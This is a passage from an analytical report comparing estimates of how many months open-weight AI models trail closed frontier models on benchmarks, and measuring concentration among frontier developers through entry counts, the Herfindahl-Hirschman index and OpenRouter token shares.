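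The researchers counted each pair of models only once per benchmark, even if the pair appeared at several thresholds. They also rejected a gap if a major model was missing from the benchmark's results and would probably have changed the dates. The AI model Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements. The researchers overruled some of its rejections but none of its acceptances.

They found that the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. In May 2026, the lag was about twice as long on held-out benchmarks, whose questions outsiders can't see, as on public ones.

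| | Public benchmarks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the study | 9 | 8 |
| Examples | GPQA-Diamond, MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam | WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR's task lengths |
| Lag in May 2026 | 4 to 6 months | 8 to 10 months |
| Main risk of error | Open developers' own scores make the lag look shorter | Faulty hosting and leaked questions make the lag look longer |

### Public and held-out tests

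The researchers attribute the difference to open developers failing to remove all benchmark questions from their training data, tuning their models to do well on known tests, or both. The newsletter Interconnects likewise presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American closed ones do, because they want to be seen as close behind. But it also calls their models strong and says it would be naive to put their success down to overfitting alone.

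*WeirdML* publishes six of its tasks as examples and gives only the names of the rest, so developers can't train on the held-out problems, though they can train on similar ones. The researchers speculate that the lag in everyday work is longer than even the held-out figure, because the large closed companies learn from many more business customers.

Other differences between the two groups of tests could account for part of the result. Several owners of held-out tests keep their questions secret from Chinese developers by running the open models through other hosting companies. A host may run a model with a subtle fault that lowers its score, so the model seems to cross the threshold later than it would have without the fault. This problem affects held-out tests most. Comparing several hosts reduces the risk but doesn't always reveal the fault.

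Some held-out questions have also reached closed developers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. The organisation behind the ARC puzzles sends its test questions to commercial models when it tests them, which carries some risk of a leak. Any advantage closed developers gained would make their models reach a given score sooner, so the measured lag would be too long.

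On public tests, the error probably runs the other way. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, every open model counted as the first past a threshold has a score from outside the exam's official leaderboard. About 70 percent of the scores on GSM8K, an older arithmetic test, come from developers' own reports. Gradient's *Hidden Capabilities Revealed* (2026) gives an example of the difference this can make. Moonshot used its own software to run Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work on a computer's command line, and reported a score of 88.3. The testing company Vals AI, which used the same software for every model it tested, measured 80.9. With thresholds every five points, using Moonshot's score would end the measured lag at the 85-point threshold, while using Vals AI's would not.

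So the true lag on public benchmarks is probably longer than four to six months, and the lag on held-out ones may be shorter than eight to ten. Open models still do worse on unseen questions, but the held-out lag is probably less than twice the public one. The researchers' audit found that one independent tester ran every model under comparable conditions on only six of the 17 benchmarks. Three of those are public (GPQA-Diamond and two mathematics tests) and three are held out (WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's). Repeating the comparison on those six would be a fairer test of the difference, and the researchers have published the data and code needed to do it.

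### Missing models and lucky scores

The threshold method assumes that every important model has a score on every benchmark, which is rarely true. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, but the study had no official ARC-AGI-2 score for it. A reader calculated that if V4 Pro had scored around 40 or 52 percent, it would have closed gaps of about five months with three models from November 2025 and eight or nine months with older ones. The researchers accepted this calculation. A US government institute had measured 46 percent, but the researchers considered its results unsuitable because it had tested models under different conditions. For example, it gave Claude Opus 4.6 63 percent, compared with about 69 percent in the official results.

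The method looks for the first model past each threshold, which is often one that got lucky and scored better than it usually would. A model with a true score of 57 percent and a typical measurement error of 3 points has about a 16 percent chance of scoring 60 or more. If a benchmark tests five such closed models, the chance that at least one passes 60 is about 58 percent. If it tests only one such open model, the chance is still 16 percent. Closed models will therefore usually seem to reach 60 first, even though the open model is equally good. The researchers acknowledge this bias and say that benchmarks typically test more closed models.

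Repeated runs reduce the error. WeirdML gives each model at least five runs per task because the same model's results vary widely. The exceptions are three expensive models, all closed, which got only two runs, so chance affects their scores more.

The 110 gaps also contain less information than 110 independent gaps would. R1 closed several on the same day, and the rule against duplicates applies only within one benchmark. The public and held-out tests share no questions, but they include many of the same models. This overlap is a good reason for the researchers' caution in saying that finding the same trend in both groups suggests, but doesn't prove, that the trend is real.

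### Whether the lag is still growing

The claim that the lag has grown since January 2025 depends heavily on R1. On WeirdML, R1 was the first capable open reasoning model but still trailed the closed ones, so open models look further behind in January 2025 on that test than on others. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's models popular. If they are right, the lag in January 2025 looked short partly because of the tests people were using, and it has grown less since then than it appears.

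The analysis based on the Artificial Analysis index found almost the opposite trend. Its longest lag, 9.8 months, was for DeepSeek-V3, which was released only weeks before R1. By June 2026, the lags had fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months. The index is weighted toward today's hard tests, on which older models all score poorly, so its early readings are less reliable. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended a downward trend on a single benchmark to predict a gap of zero on 3 December 2026.

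Newer models have also arrived since the study ended. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated in July that K3 had cut the lag to perhaps three to five months, from a disputed six to nine. According to Gradient, K3 scored 74.7 percent on an index of held-out tests from Vals AI, against 75.1 percent for Claude Fable 5, released only weeks earlier. A near tie on held-out tests is stronger evidence of catching up than a tie on public ones.

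Gradient's results on the same tests varied widely by subject. K3 was almost level with Fable 5 at extracting answers from long credit agreements, but scored 44.2 percent on legal research, where Claude Opus 5 scored 55.3. K3 ranked 18th of 76 models at medical coding and 33rd of 90 on mortgage tax. Gradient invests in the field and had already predicted a gap in professional expertise, so it had a reason to emphasise these results. Still, they suggest that the type of task matters as well as whether the questions are secret. The 17-benchmark study had too little data to separate the two effects, because all three of its reasoning tests were held out.

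Moonshot's own results for Kimi K3.1 Pro vary just as much. The model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but only 31.5 percent on Program Bench, compared with 65 for Opus 5.5. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reported these figures and the model's rank on Agent Arena, a leaderboard that uses signals from real work sessions, such as users' complaints and failed commands. The model ranked first among open models and 13th overall.

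Thirteenth place on the leaderboard doesn't show how far behind in time a model is, since the twelve models above it could all be a few weeks old. The scores are also hard to convert into a lag, because each is relative to the average of the models tested. That average rises as better models join, so equal scores from March and November don't represent the same ability. The threshold method needs a scale that stays fixed from when the closed model crosses the threshold until the open one does.

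## Why published estimates of the lag disagree

Combining many benchmarks into one estimate of each model's ability gives a steadier scale than a single leaderboard. Two organisations measured the lag this way in May 2026, both using versions of item response theory, a method for working out a student's ability from exam answers. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, while the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by about eight.

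### From test results to a single ability

Suppose Anna answers 90 percent of an easy exam correctly and Ben answers 60 percent of a hard one. Their percentages alone don't show who is better. Now suppose Carla took both exams and got 90 percent on the easy one and 30 percent on the hard one. Anna matched Carla's score on the easy exam, and Ben scored twice as high as Carla on the hard one, so Ben is probably the strongest of the three. Item response theory is a way to make comparisons like this for every student and every question at once. Here the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks.

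The simplest version, which CAISI uses, gives each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, δ. The chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50 percent. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.7 on every question. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

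CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a question. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. For a question that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, the scale implies a 75 percent chance of success for Opus 4.6 and a 93 percent chance for GPT-5.5.

The Epoch Capabilities Index treats each benchmark as one question and estimates how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. In its version, CAISI uses individual tasks and assumes they all separate models equally sharply. Epoch AI needs only a model's overall score on each benchmark, so it can include results from many testers, while CAISI runs the tests itself.

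Neither scale contains dates. To get a lag, the analyst has to find out when closed models had the ability that the open model has now, and can reasonably use more than one rule to do that.

### Epoch AI's three months and four months

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of about three months since January 2023. The calculated figure was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The average gap in ability was 7 index points, with an interval of 0 to 14. Epoch AI plotted the scores of the best closed and best open models over time, then measured the horizontal distance between the two lines at each score. It counted an open model as having caught up when the difference in scores was not statistically significant. For example, DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, so Epoch AI counted GPT-4 as matched after about 14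 months.

The lag varies widely around its average. In 2024, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

Epoch AI changed its calculation for the May 2026 estimate. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the last date when the closed frontier was not significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average, and the average gap was 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11.

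The two estimates are poor evidence that open models were falling behind, although Epoch AI describes the four-month gap as slightly larger than the earlier one. Four months is well inside the earlier estimate's interval. The earlier estimate also covers nearly three years and the later one only five months, and they use different averaging methods.

Epoch AI had also revised its scores. It recalculates every model's score when it adds new results. In the October data, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.6 and GPT-5 scored 150. By the following May, the same version of R1 had risen to 142.2 while GPT-5 stayed at 150, so the gap had shrunk by 2.6 points although neither model had changed. Epoch AI's trend for the frontier is 14 points a year, which makes the revision equivalent to about two months of progress.

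At that rate of 14 points a year, an 8-point gap should take about seven months to close, but Epoch AI reported a lag of four months in the May figures. Much of the difference comes from how it treats near ties. It re-estimates the scores many times from random samples of the data and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 percent of those samples. Kimi K2.6, the best open model in the May data, scored 151.6, while Gemini 3 Pro, from the previous November, scored 153.5. If Kimi wins in at least 5 percent of samples, Epoch AI treats Gemini 3 Pro as matched and measures the lag from December, when the slightly better GPT-5.2 came out. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

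The lenient rule reduces the risk that noise alone will make one model count as behind another, but it also makes the lag look shorter when the scores are more uncertain. The six-month figure is the better one for a forecaster who wants to know when an open model has probably matched a closed one.

### CAISI's eight months

CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, so it couldn't pick the tests on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly. The suite has nine benchmarks in five domains. Two are held out: a semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and PortBench, which CAISI built to test whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language.

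| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
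| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |

CAISI concluded from these results that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own estimate of the lag was shorter. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire quotes DeepSeek's technical paper as saying that the model trails the frontier "by approximately 3 to 6 months". The paper's benchmark results suggest an even shorter lag, since by CAISI's reading they put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The published lags for this one model are therefore two months, three to six months, and eight months, and they differ even if every score is accepted.

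CAISI's estimate has weaknesses too. Its formula assumes that a model with higher ability has a better chance of answering every question correctly. Opus 4.6 has the higher ability score, yet DeepSeek V4 Pro beat it on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics. Some of those wins are small enough to be luck, but together they suggest that a single ability score can't describe both models well.

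The estimated lag therefore depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI gives each domain equal weight, so three mathematics benchmarks together count as much as one set of puzzles. In plain averages of the percentages, Opus 4.6 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by about 5 points when each benchmark counts equally, and by nearly 8 when each domain does. Equal weighting by domain is sensible, but someone who mainly wants a model for mathematics would see no lag between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6.

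CAISI also gave every model the same token budget and the same basic software for doing tasks. That is fair in one sense, but it doesn't show what each model can do with a larger budget. The Decoder reports a cybersecurity study by Lyptus Research in which GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. A cheap open model might do better in a test that set the same spending limit for every model instead of the same token limit.

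Outsiders can't fully check the result either. CAISI had not published a full description of PortBench or of its statistical method, and it estimated DeepSeek's cybersecurity score from a sample of the tasks. *How far behind are open models?* leaves out CAISI's figures because of a mismatch that may be partly due to CAISI averaging ARC-AGI-2 scores differently from the official leaderboard. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, which enforces the controls on chip exports to China. McGuire treats the model's lag as a sign that those controls are working, so the department has an interest in the result.

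These are reasons to be cautious about the exact figure, but none shows that eight months is too long. CAISI ran the model on hardware it rented and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score, which makes a faulty setup unlikely.

CAISI's chart compares Chinese models with American ones, while Epoch AI compares open and closed models from any country. DeepSeek V4 Pro had no index score in Epoch AI's May data, so the two estimates didn't include the same leading open model. Applying Epoch AI's stricter rule removes two of the four months' difference between the estimates. The rest could come from the choice of model, the held-out tests or the weights, but the published figures aren't enough to separate these effects.

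### Estimates for cybersecurity

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the lag in one domain, cyber. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The range comes from two kinds of test. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a code, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps across about 20 computers that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that one, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for eleven steps, then stalled. Overall it got about as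 far as Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months.

DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on that network than the headline range suggests. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't at the closed frontier for cybersecurity even then. Its lag on this test was therefore more than seven months, closer to CAISI's overall estimate. AISI treats the network tests as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. AISI also did little to elicit the open models' best performance, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

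AISI presents the lag as preparation time for people who defend computer systems. But its figures are release-day lags for abilities that open models have already matched. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured, and AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match them. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model on cybersecurity at its release, though it was still well below the strongest closed American models. CAISI later reported that early tests by the two institutes placed Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2.

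In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a new estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. This estimate covers only cybersecurity, so comparing it with the four months from May does not show that the lag grew by half. It uses a separate index, which Epoch AI first built from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. Most of these measure how well a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack. The Lyptus study, which used 291 tasks and rated models by the length of task they could complete, found a lag of about 5.7 months. Cybersecurity estimates from three organisations range from roughly four to seven months, with longer lags on longer attacks.

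### Estimates by era and by task length

Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the research company SemiAnalysis in August 2026, argue that no single set of benchmarks can cover the whole history of language models. They divide that history into three eras, choose benchmarks for each, and measure how long open models took to match each era's first leading closed model.

In the early era, Llama 3.1 405B overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 17 months after the closed model's launch. In the reasoning era, an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the lag halves with each era.

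That pattern depends on three numbers, two of which are open to dispute. GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same benchmarks, but open models needed six months to pass it. For the reasoning era, the first version of R1 in the 17-benchmark study had matched o1-preview on several individual tests after only 4.3 months. With that figure, the lag didn't shrink between the second era and the third.

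The leading closed developers also release models more often now. Cloutier and colleagues give an average of 213 days between releases in the first era, 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Dividing each era's catch-up time by its average interval gives about 2.4 releases in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 in the third. Open models caught up sooner, but the closed developers had time for a similar or greater number of new releases in that time. Each release may be a smaller step than before, so this doesn't prove that the gap in ability stayed the same.

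Release dates also don't account for the time developers spend testing models after training. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate that at most 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Claude Fable 5. If open developers release their models soon after training, they are further behind in building models than release dates suggest, perhaps by several months.

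The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's measurements of task length to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months. Mozilla estimates that the best closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models can, and that the closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months. Growth by a factor of 1.74 is about 0.8 of a doubling, which takes about 4.4 months (0.8 × 5.5).

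However, Mozilla also estimates that the open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, so the 4.4-month lag can't last on Mozilla's own figures. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, calls its calculation a simplified reproduction. It reports a gap of five points on Epoch AI's index on 1 September, smaller than the average of eight from the spring. It also says the gap "resets every release cycle", which is a good reason not to treat one day's reading as a trend.

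### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Models | Tests | Who ran them | Definition of the lag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open and closed models since January 2023 | Index of many benchmarks | Various testers | Average time until an open model is not significantly worse | 3.5 months |
| CFR, quoting DeepSeek, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek | DeepSeek, at least in part | Not stated | 3 to 6 months |
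| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks, two held out | CAISI | Age of the American frontier model with similar ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open model on each day since January | Index of many benchmarks | Various testers | Average time since the frontier was last not significantly better | 4 months (6 under the strict rule) |
| The Decoder on Lyptus Research, 2026 | Open and closed models | 291 cybersecurity tasks | Lyptus Research | Difference in time between models with similar task lengths | 5.7 months |
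| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cybersecurity tasks and simulated networks | AISI | Time between the releases of two comparable models | 4 to 7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | First leading closed model of each era and the open model that matched it | A different set for each era | Mostly SemiAnalysis | Time between the two releases | 8.5 months, then 4.8 to 6 |
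| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open and closed models | METR's task lengths | METR | Time for closed models to make up the difference in task length | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Index of cybersecurity benchmarks | Various testers | Time since the closed frontier had the same score | 6 to 7 months |

No two estimates in the table use the same models, tests and definition of the lag. A trend line drawn through them by date would therefore mostly reflect these differences rather than changes in the lag.

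Some of the disagreement is easy to trace, because a few sources let us change one choice and keep nearly everything else the same.

| Choice | Shorter lag | Longer lag |
|---|---|---|
| Count a near tie as catching up, or require a higher score (Epoch AI's May data) | 4 months | 6 months |
| Start the era of agents with Opus 4.5 or with GPT-5.2 | 4.8 months | 6 months |
| Match o1-preview on individual tests or on a combined score | 4.3 months | 8.5 months |
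| Judge DeepSeek V4 Pro by its developer's benchmarks or by CAISI's | 2 months | 8 months |

Any of these choices can change the estimated lag by more than the difference between Epoch AI's two headline figures. Using held-out tests instead of public ones has about as large an effect, since it roughly doubled the lag in the 17-benchmark study.

### Real differences between domains

To find out whether open models lag further in some domains, we need results from one tester who treated all the domains alike. The best example is CAISI's table, in which DeepSeek V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and was about level in science, but trailed it by 14 points in cybersecurity, 16 on PortBench and 17 on the puzzles. In late 2025, CAISI had found much the same pattern in an earlier open model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 93.1 percent on the SMT mathematics contest, above GPT-5's 91.8,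 but only 40 percent on a set of hacking challenges, where GPT-5 scored 73.5.

The pattern has held across two developers, and AISI's results support it, because the same open model was further behind on long attacks than on short tasks. The weakness therefore seems real and seems to lie in long or unfamiliar work. Mozilla's report also supports this. When models had to find several facts in a million-token text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41 percent.

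Every model in CAISI's table scored at least 90 percent on all three mathematics contests, so those tests have little room left to show a lag. Harder problems might reveal one. Gaps also appear on tests that don't involve autonomy. Epoch AI found that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

A forecaster who needs one number should therefore choose the domain first. Four months is a fair estimate for general benchmarks if near ties count as catching up. For multi-step cybersecurity work, six or seven months is a safer estimate. For unfamiliar tasks, the held-out tests suggest eight months or more.

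### What a steady lag supports

Suppose the lag stays at about six months until 2030. Supporters of diffusion could say that anyone can download a model with each new ability within about six months of its first appearance. Supporters of concentration could say that the best model has been closed the whole time. Both would be right, because the first claim is about a fixed level of capability and the second is about the moving frontier. A steady lag is about equally probable under either view, so it hardly favours one over the other.

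For some purposes, only the fixed level matters. In late October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users, and turn them into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox users are no safer because a closed model could have done it sooner or better. For this kind of danger, a steady lag means the capability still spreads, but later, and the length of the lag determines how much time defenders have.

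In a contest between rivals, the same lag gives a company that always uses the best closed model a permanent advantage of several months over a competitor that uses the best open one. A lag of a given length also means a larger capability gap than it used to. Epoch AI's index rose by only 6 points a year for models without reasoning, so a six-month lag was a gap of about 3 points then and is about 7 now.

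A steady lag does count against the more extreme forecasts on both sides: that open models would catch up by a given date, and that followers with a fixed budget must fall further behind each year. At the growth rates in *Meek Models*, such a follower's lag would grow by about six months each year (1 − ln 3.92 ÷ ln 14, or 0.48 of a year), and none of the estimates above shows the lag growing that fast.

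Open developers may have avoided this by raising their spending as fast as the leaders. But spending alone doesn't explain how close they are. OpenAI spent about 23 times as much on research compute in 2024 as Z.ai did in the year to mid-2025. In *Meek Models*, the leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, so a developer with a twenty-third as much should trail by ln 23 ÷ ln 14 years, or about 14 months. Most published lags are half that or less. Z.ai may have increased its budget since then, or spent it more efficiently. Benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are. Followers may also save money by learning from the leaders' models, in which case the lag could stay short only as long as the leaders allow this.

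We also don't know whether the lag is steady. AISI found that it had narrowed for cybersecurity, the 17-benchmark study found that it had grown since early 2025, and Cloutier and colleagues found that it was halving. Epoch AI's intervals are too wide to rule out a change of a month or two in either direction.

Forecasters can settle future disputes about the lag by agreeing on one method now. They could use Epoch AI's daily average under its strict rule, which gave a lag of six months for early 2026, and repeat the calculation for the first five months of 2028. A forecaster who expects AI to spread might predict a lag of less than three months, while one who expects concentration might predict more than twelve. A result of seven months would show that both were wrong. They should also recalculate the 2026 figure from the 2028 edition of the index, because a revision to old scores could otherwise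 look like a change in the lag.

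## Counting entrants and measuring market shares

The lag between open and closed models depends only on the best model of each kind. The lag could be six months whether one company or twenty published good open models. A forecaster who predicts how many developers will share the frontier therefore has to count them and measure each one's market share.

### What counts as a new entrant

A developer should count as a new entrant to the frontier only if it comes within a stated distance of the best model, stays there for a stated time, and gets there with a model it trained itself.

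The distance could be eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the average gap between the best open and closed models in early 2026. Epoch AI compares that gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The table below applies this distance and two others to nine large developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai), using scores that Epoch AI published in mid-2026.

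| Distance from the top score | Developers, end of May 2025 | Developers, mid-June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3 | 2 |
| 8 points | 6 | 5 |
| 10 points | 6 | 8 |

The group shrank when the limit was eight points but grew when it was ten. In 2026 Alibaba missed the eight-point limit by a tenth of a point, although the uncertainty interval around its score was almost ten points wide. A result deserves little weight if a slightly different limit would reverse it.

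The time condition matters because the top score rises by about 14 points a year. A developer that matches the best model and then releases nothing will be eight points behind after about seven months. A developer can therefore pass a six-month test with one good model but needs at least two to pass a twelve-month test.

Under a six-month rule, DeepSeek entered the frontier and later left it, but under a twelve-month rule it never entered. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, scored three points below OpenAI's o1. Later releases kept the company within about eight points of the top score until Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it that November. By April 2026, DeepSeek's new V4 Pro was more than eleven points behind.

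The last condition excludes companies like Nous Research and Arcee AI, which made Hermes 2 Theta by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3. A developer still counts as an entrant if it trains its own model on rented chips or partly on a leader's outputs, though whether it depends on the leader is a separate question.

### Exits, returns and mergers

Counting the companies that reach the frontier without subtracting those that fall behind would make any market seem to spread. The French company Mistral was less than three points behind the top score in July 2024 and almost twelve behind by May 2025. Because Mistral still releases models, nobody announced that it had left the frontier, and a forecaster would notice only by checking the scores of earlier entrants.

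Developers can also return to the frontier after falling behind. Meta was one point behind the top in July 2024, fell fourteen points behind in the spring of 2025, and came back to within about three points with Muse Spark in April 2026. Its return adds one to the count of frontier developers, but it is poor evidence that the frontier has opened to newcomers, because Meta was already one of the richest companies in the field.

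A list of developers from the start of the period helps prevent survivorship bias, the mistake of studying only the companies that lasted. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek named OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection AI, Hugging Face and Cohere as leading developers with large technology companies among their investors. Only OpenAI and Anthropic were within eight points of the top in June 2026. The other three count as exits only if they had previously met the definition.

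The rule that companies with the same majority owner count as one also covers mergers. Google combined its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023, but they already had the same owner, so the number of independent developers didn't change. SpaceX's purchase of xAI didn't change it either, because SpaceX had no frontier model of its own. If OpenAI bought Anthropic, the number would fall by one even if both companies' models stayed on sale.

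### Turnover at the top

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks each. All 17 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the frequent changes in the lead do not show that the market was open to new entrants.

The lead passed between those three companies less often than the top model changed, because roughly half the changes replaced one OpenAI model with another. Based on the release dates in the index, OpenAI held first place for about 80 percent of the period, Anthropic for 15 percent and Google for 5 percent.

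These percentages exaggerate OpenAI's dominance, because the leader gets full credit for even a small lead. In June 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI also counts any rise in the top score as a change of lead, and notes that some of the differences are within the margin of error. Frequent changes of lead are good evidence that the three companies compete closely, but they aren't evidence of whether a fourth can join them.

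### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

A simple count treats a developer with 40 percent of the market and one with 1 percent as equals. Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large shares more weight. A monopoly has an HHI of 1, and ten equal firms have an HHI of 0.1. Regulators often use percentages instead of fractions, which gives a monopoly an HHI of 10,000. With fractions, the inverse, 1/HHI, is the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same HHI.

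Suppose four developers have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent:

HHI = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30

The inverse is about 3.3, so this market is as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal firms. Now suppose ten entrants each take one percentage point from the leader. The shares become 30, 30, 20 and 10 percent, plus ten of 1 percent:

HHI = 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 10 × 0.0001 = 0.231

The number of developers has risen from 4 to 14, but the equivalent number has risen only to 4.3. Two other cases show that most of this increase comes from the leader's loss of market share rather than from the newcomers.

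| What happens | Number of developers | Equivalent number |
|---|---|---|
| No entry | 4 | 3.3 |
| Ten entrants take one point each from the leader | 14 | 4.3 |
| One entrant takes ten points from the leader | 5 | 4.2 |
| Ten entrants take one point each from the smallest developer, which closes | 13 | 3.4 |

In the last case, the number of developers more than triples while the market stays almost as concentrated as before. The predictions that "many new developers will enter" and that "the market will remain concentrated" would both come true.

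The HHI doesn't show which companies hold the shares. If an unknown company replaced the leader and took over its 40 percent share, the index wouldn't change. A forecaster should therefore report the number of developers, the HHI, and which companies entered and left.

### Shares of tokens

Calculating the HHI requires a measure of market share, and the most frequently updated one for AI is the number of tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to most commercial models through one account. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* analysed twelve months of OpenRouter data and found that DeepSeek processed 16.8 percent of the tokens, Anthropic 12.1 percent and Mistral 0.6 percent. Rankings changed quickly. xAI ranked first for three months in late 2025, then dropped out of the top five. DeepSeek fell to seventh in March 2026 but was first by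 June.

The total also grew about eighteenfold in eleven months. A developer whose share halved over that time would still be processing nine times as many tokens, so a falling share doesn't necessarily mean customers are leaving.

Chinese models have gained the most share. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, citing CNBC, puts their share at an average of 11 percent in 2025 and more than 30 percent in every week after 8 February 2026. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* also cites CNBC but gives 6 to 13 percent for February, so at least one outlet has probably misreported the figure or used a different definition.

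The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that Chinese models processed 86.7 trillion tokens in the week of 5 to 11 October and American models 19 trillion. Chinese models therefore processed at least 50 percent of the week's 172 trillion tokens. Their exact share can't be calculated from these figures, which add up to only 106 trillion, apparently because they cover only the nine most-used models. Chinese models had 82 percent of that smaller total. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) has newer figures with the same limitation. In the week to 22 November, six Chinese models in the top nine processed 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, or 53 percent.

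The October report also gives a lower bound on the HHI. One DeepSeek model had 24 percent of all tokens. The next four models, from Z.ai, Xiaomi, StepFun and Tencent, had between 5 and 7 percent each, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 3 percent. The squares of those six shares add up to 0.072. Including these developers' other models and the remaining developers can only increase the total, so OpenRouter was at least as concentrated as a market of 14 equal firms.

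OpenRouter covers only part of the market. Journal du Net points out that many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which probably explains why OpenAI never ranked first on OpenRouter. The service also suits customers who like to switch between models, so its shares probably change faster than those of the market as a whole.

### Revenue and downloads

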